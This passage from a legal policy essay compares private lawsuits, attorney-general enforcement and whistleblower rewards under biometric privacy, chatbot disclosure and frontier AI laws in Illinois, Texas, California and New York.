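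*Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) then greatly increased the potential damages. A manager at the hamburger chain had scanned her finger for years to use the company's computers and see her payslips. The court ruled 4–3 that every scan could be a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to some 9,500 workers. The majority said that judges could award less, and invited the legislature to reconsider the law.

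In August 2024, the legislature amended the law to limit each person to one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. Under that limit, 9,500 workers could claim $9.5 million at $1,000 each. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million. The 15 years of uncertainty about what counted as a violation support the opponents' complaint about private suits, but the amendment shows that legislators can fix the problem without abolishing the suits.

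Texas got larger settlements than Illinois plaintiffs did, with far fewer cases. But Facebook paid about $51 per resident in Illinois and, after renaming itself Meta, about $45 per resident in Texas. The states differed more in who got the money. More than a million Facebook users in Illinois received several hundred dollars each, while Texans received no direct payments.

Private plaintiffs also acted much earlier than Texas, suing Facebook in 2015. The settlement required Facebook to turn face recognition off by default for class members and delete their stored face data unless they consented. In November 2021 the company announced that it would shut down the whole system. The Texas cases did more to punish past conduct than to change company practices. The state sued Facebook three months after that announcement, and when Google settled with Texas, it said that the claims concerned old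 policies and that it wouldn't have to change its products.

Advocacy groups won perhaps the largest change in a company's conduct. The American Civil Liberties Union and others sued Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition tool. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide. The plaintiffs did not seek damages, so the usual concern about lawyers chasing large payouts hardly applies.

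Yet the Texas law had some effect even while nobody enforced it. In 2018 Google blocked users in Texas and Illinois from an app feature that matched their selfies with paintings. Sony didn't sell its face-recognising robot dog in Illinois. Whether keeping these products out counts as a success depends on whether the people who missed out would have wanted them.

This comparison can't show what private suits would do for AI safety. The Illinois and Texas laws differ in their penalties and consent rules, as well as in who may sue. Texas may also have benefited from Illinois's cases, which had already exposed Facebook's practices and shown that the company would pay. Federal regulators were also pressing Facebook over face recognition, so no one can attribute its decision to the Illinois suit alone. Most importantly, every unlawful face scan involves an identifiable person, but most violations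 of a frontier AI law do not.

### Laws that divide enforcement differently

California allowed private suits over companion chatbots two weeks after it rejected them for frontier models. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human. They must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be children to take a break. A person injured by a violation can sue for damages, a court order and legal fees.

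The private right of action in SB 243 makes fairly good economic sense, because a chatbot's victims are identifiable, they or their families have a strong reason to sue, and most companies can pay for one injury. But the law shares some of the weakness that caused trouble in Illinois, because it awards at least $1,000 per violation without defining a violation. If a chatbot failed 200 times to remind a child to take a break, and the child was injured, the family might claim $1,000 or $200,000. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state each year on how they handle suicidal users. A missing report would rarely injure anyone, so private plaintiffs probably couldn't enforce that duty.

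Illinois's SB 317, which would have made a different tradeoff, passed the state Senate but does not appear to have become law. Its sponsor, Senator Rachel Ventura, complained of customers "trapped in frustrating conversations that lead nowhere", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Ventura legislation requiring human interaction transparency for AI chatbots through disclosure requirement*.

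The Illinois Senate's text of the *Consumer Artificial Intelligence Notice Act* would require a business to tell customers at the start of a conversation that they are talking to an automated system. Anyone who suffers actual damage from a violation could sue. The attorney general or any county prosecutor could also sue over a pattern of violations, after giving the business seven days' notice and a chance to promise compliance. Private plaintiffs would not have to give notice.

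In return, the bill would bar home-rule cities from regulating such disclosures themselves, the restriction that briefly appeared in SB 315. Businesses would get one statewide rule, and customers could enforce it without depending on one official. That is better for residents than Texas's HB 149, which overrides local rules on AI use and leaves its enforcement to the state.

However, customers might rarely use the private right of action in SB 317. A customer who wastes twenty minutes arguing with a chatbot has probably not suffered damage that a court would compensate. Someone who missed a refund deadline because she thought a human employee had accepted her request would have a better claim, but few lawyers would take a case over the refund for a coat. Prosecutors would have to enforce the rule for customers who could not bring their own suits.

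Under New York's FAIR Business Practices Act, private people can sue over deceptive practices, but only the attorney general can sue over unfair or abusive ones. Governor Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, the same day as the RAISE Act, and signed amendments to both on 27 March 2026. Under the amended text described in Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026), a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The attorney general must normally give a company ten days to explain why she shouldn't sue.

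The original bill would have let individuals sue over all three kinds of practice and claim $1,000 on top of their losses. Legislators removed both provisions before the bill passed, according to Inside Class Actions, a law blog.

It makes sense to let private plaintiffs sue over deception but leave unfairness claims to the attorney general. To prove deception, a plaintiff mainly has to compare a company's claims with what it did. Proving unfairness requires weighing a product's benefits against its dangers, and an official who answers to the whole state is better placed to decide when to ask a court to do that. The same division could work for frontier AI. A customer could sue a developer that lied about testing a model, while the attorney general would decide whether to challenge the release of a model as too dangerous.

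### Designs between public and private enforcement

**Allowing suits only for actual injury** is the safest way to add private enforcement, because it avoids the $17 billion problem. But it would add little to the negligence claims that injured people already have, and it would not cover a skipped test that caused no harm, which is the kind of violation a preventive law most needs to catch.

Requiring plaintiffs to give a developer notice and time to cure before suing works much better for a missing document, such as an unpublished transparency report, than for a test the developer should have run before releasing a model. The cure periods in the general AI laws have the same limitation. California's Consumer Privacy Act addresses a similar problem in its private right of action for data breaches by letting a company avoid a claim for statutory damages if it cures the violation within 30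 days, but not counting tighter security after the breach as a cure.

A state could allow private suits only if the attorney general declines to act. California uses this design in Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires businesses to warn people about toxic chemicals. A private enforcer must give the company and public prosecutors 60 days' notice, and may sue only if no prosecutor is already pursuing the case. The plaintiff does not have to show an injury. Under such a rule, the Midas Project could have sent Attorney General Bonta a notice about GPT-5.3-Codex and taken the dispute to court itself if he did nothing.

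Proposition 65 also shows the risks of private enforcement. Private enforcers settle hundreds of cases a year, lawyers' fees take most of the money, and many businesses post warnings whether or not they need them. A private right of action under the frontier AI laws would attract fewer routine claims because those laws cover so few companies. Legislators could further reduce the incentive to sue by limiting private plaintiffs to court orders and legal costs, with any penalty going to the state. They would still have to decide whether a private plaintiff could sue after an attorney general had investigated and found no wrongdoing. Barring the suit would let a friendly attorney general protect a company, but allowing it would require a court to hear a case that the state considered baseless.

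**Rewards for whistleblowers.** Most violations are invisible from outside, a problem that rewards address and private suits do little to solve. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects when their tips lead to penalties of more than $1 million, and has paid out over $2 billion. The attorney general would still control each case, so the state would keep a single interpretation of the law.

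Paying informants a share of the penalty would not work well under the frontier laws because their penalties are too small. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, so it could never exceed the Commission's threshold for a reward. Even without that threshold, a 30% share would be at most $300,000. Some AI researchers earn more than that in a year, and an informant might never work for a leading developer again. A legislature could raise the penalties or pay a larger fixed reward from public funds. It would also need to cover contractors, whom SB 53 does not protect.
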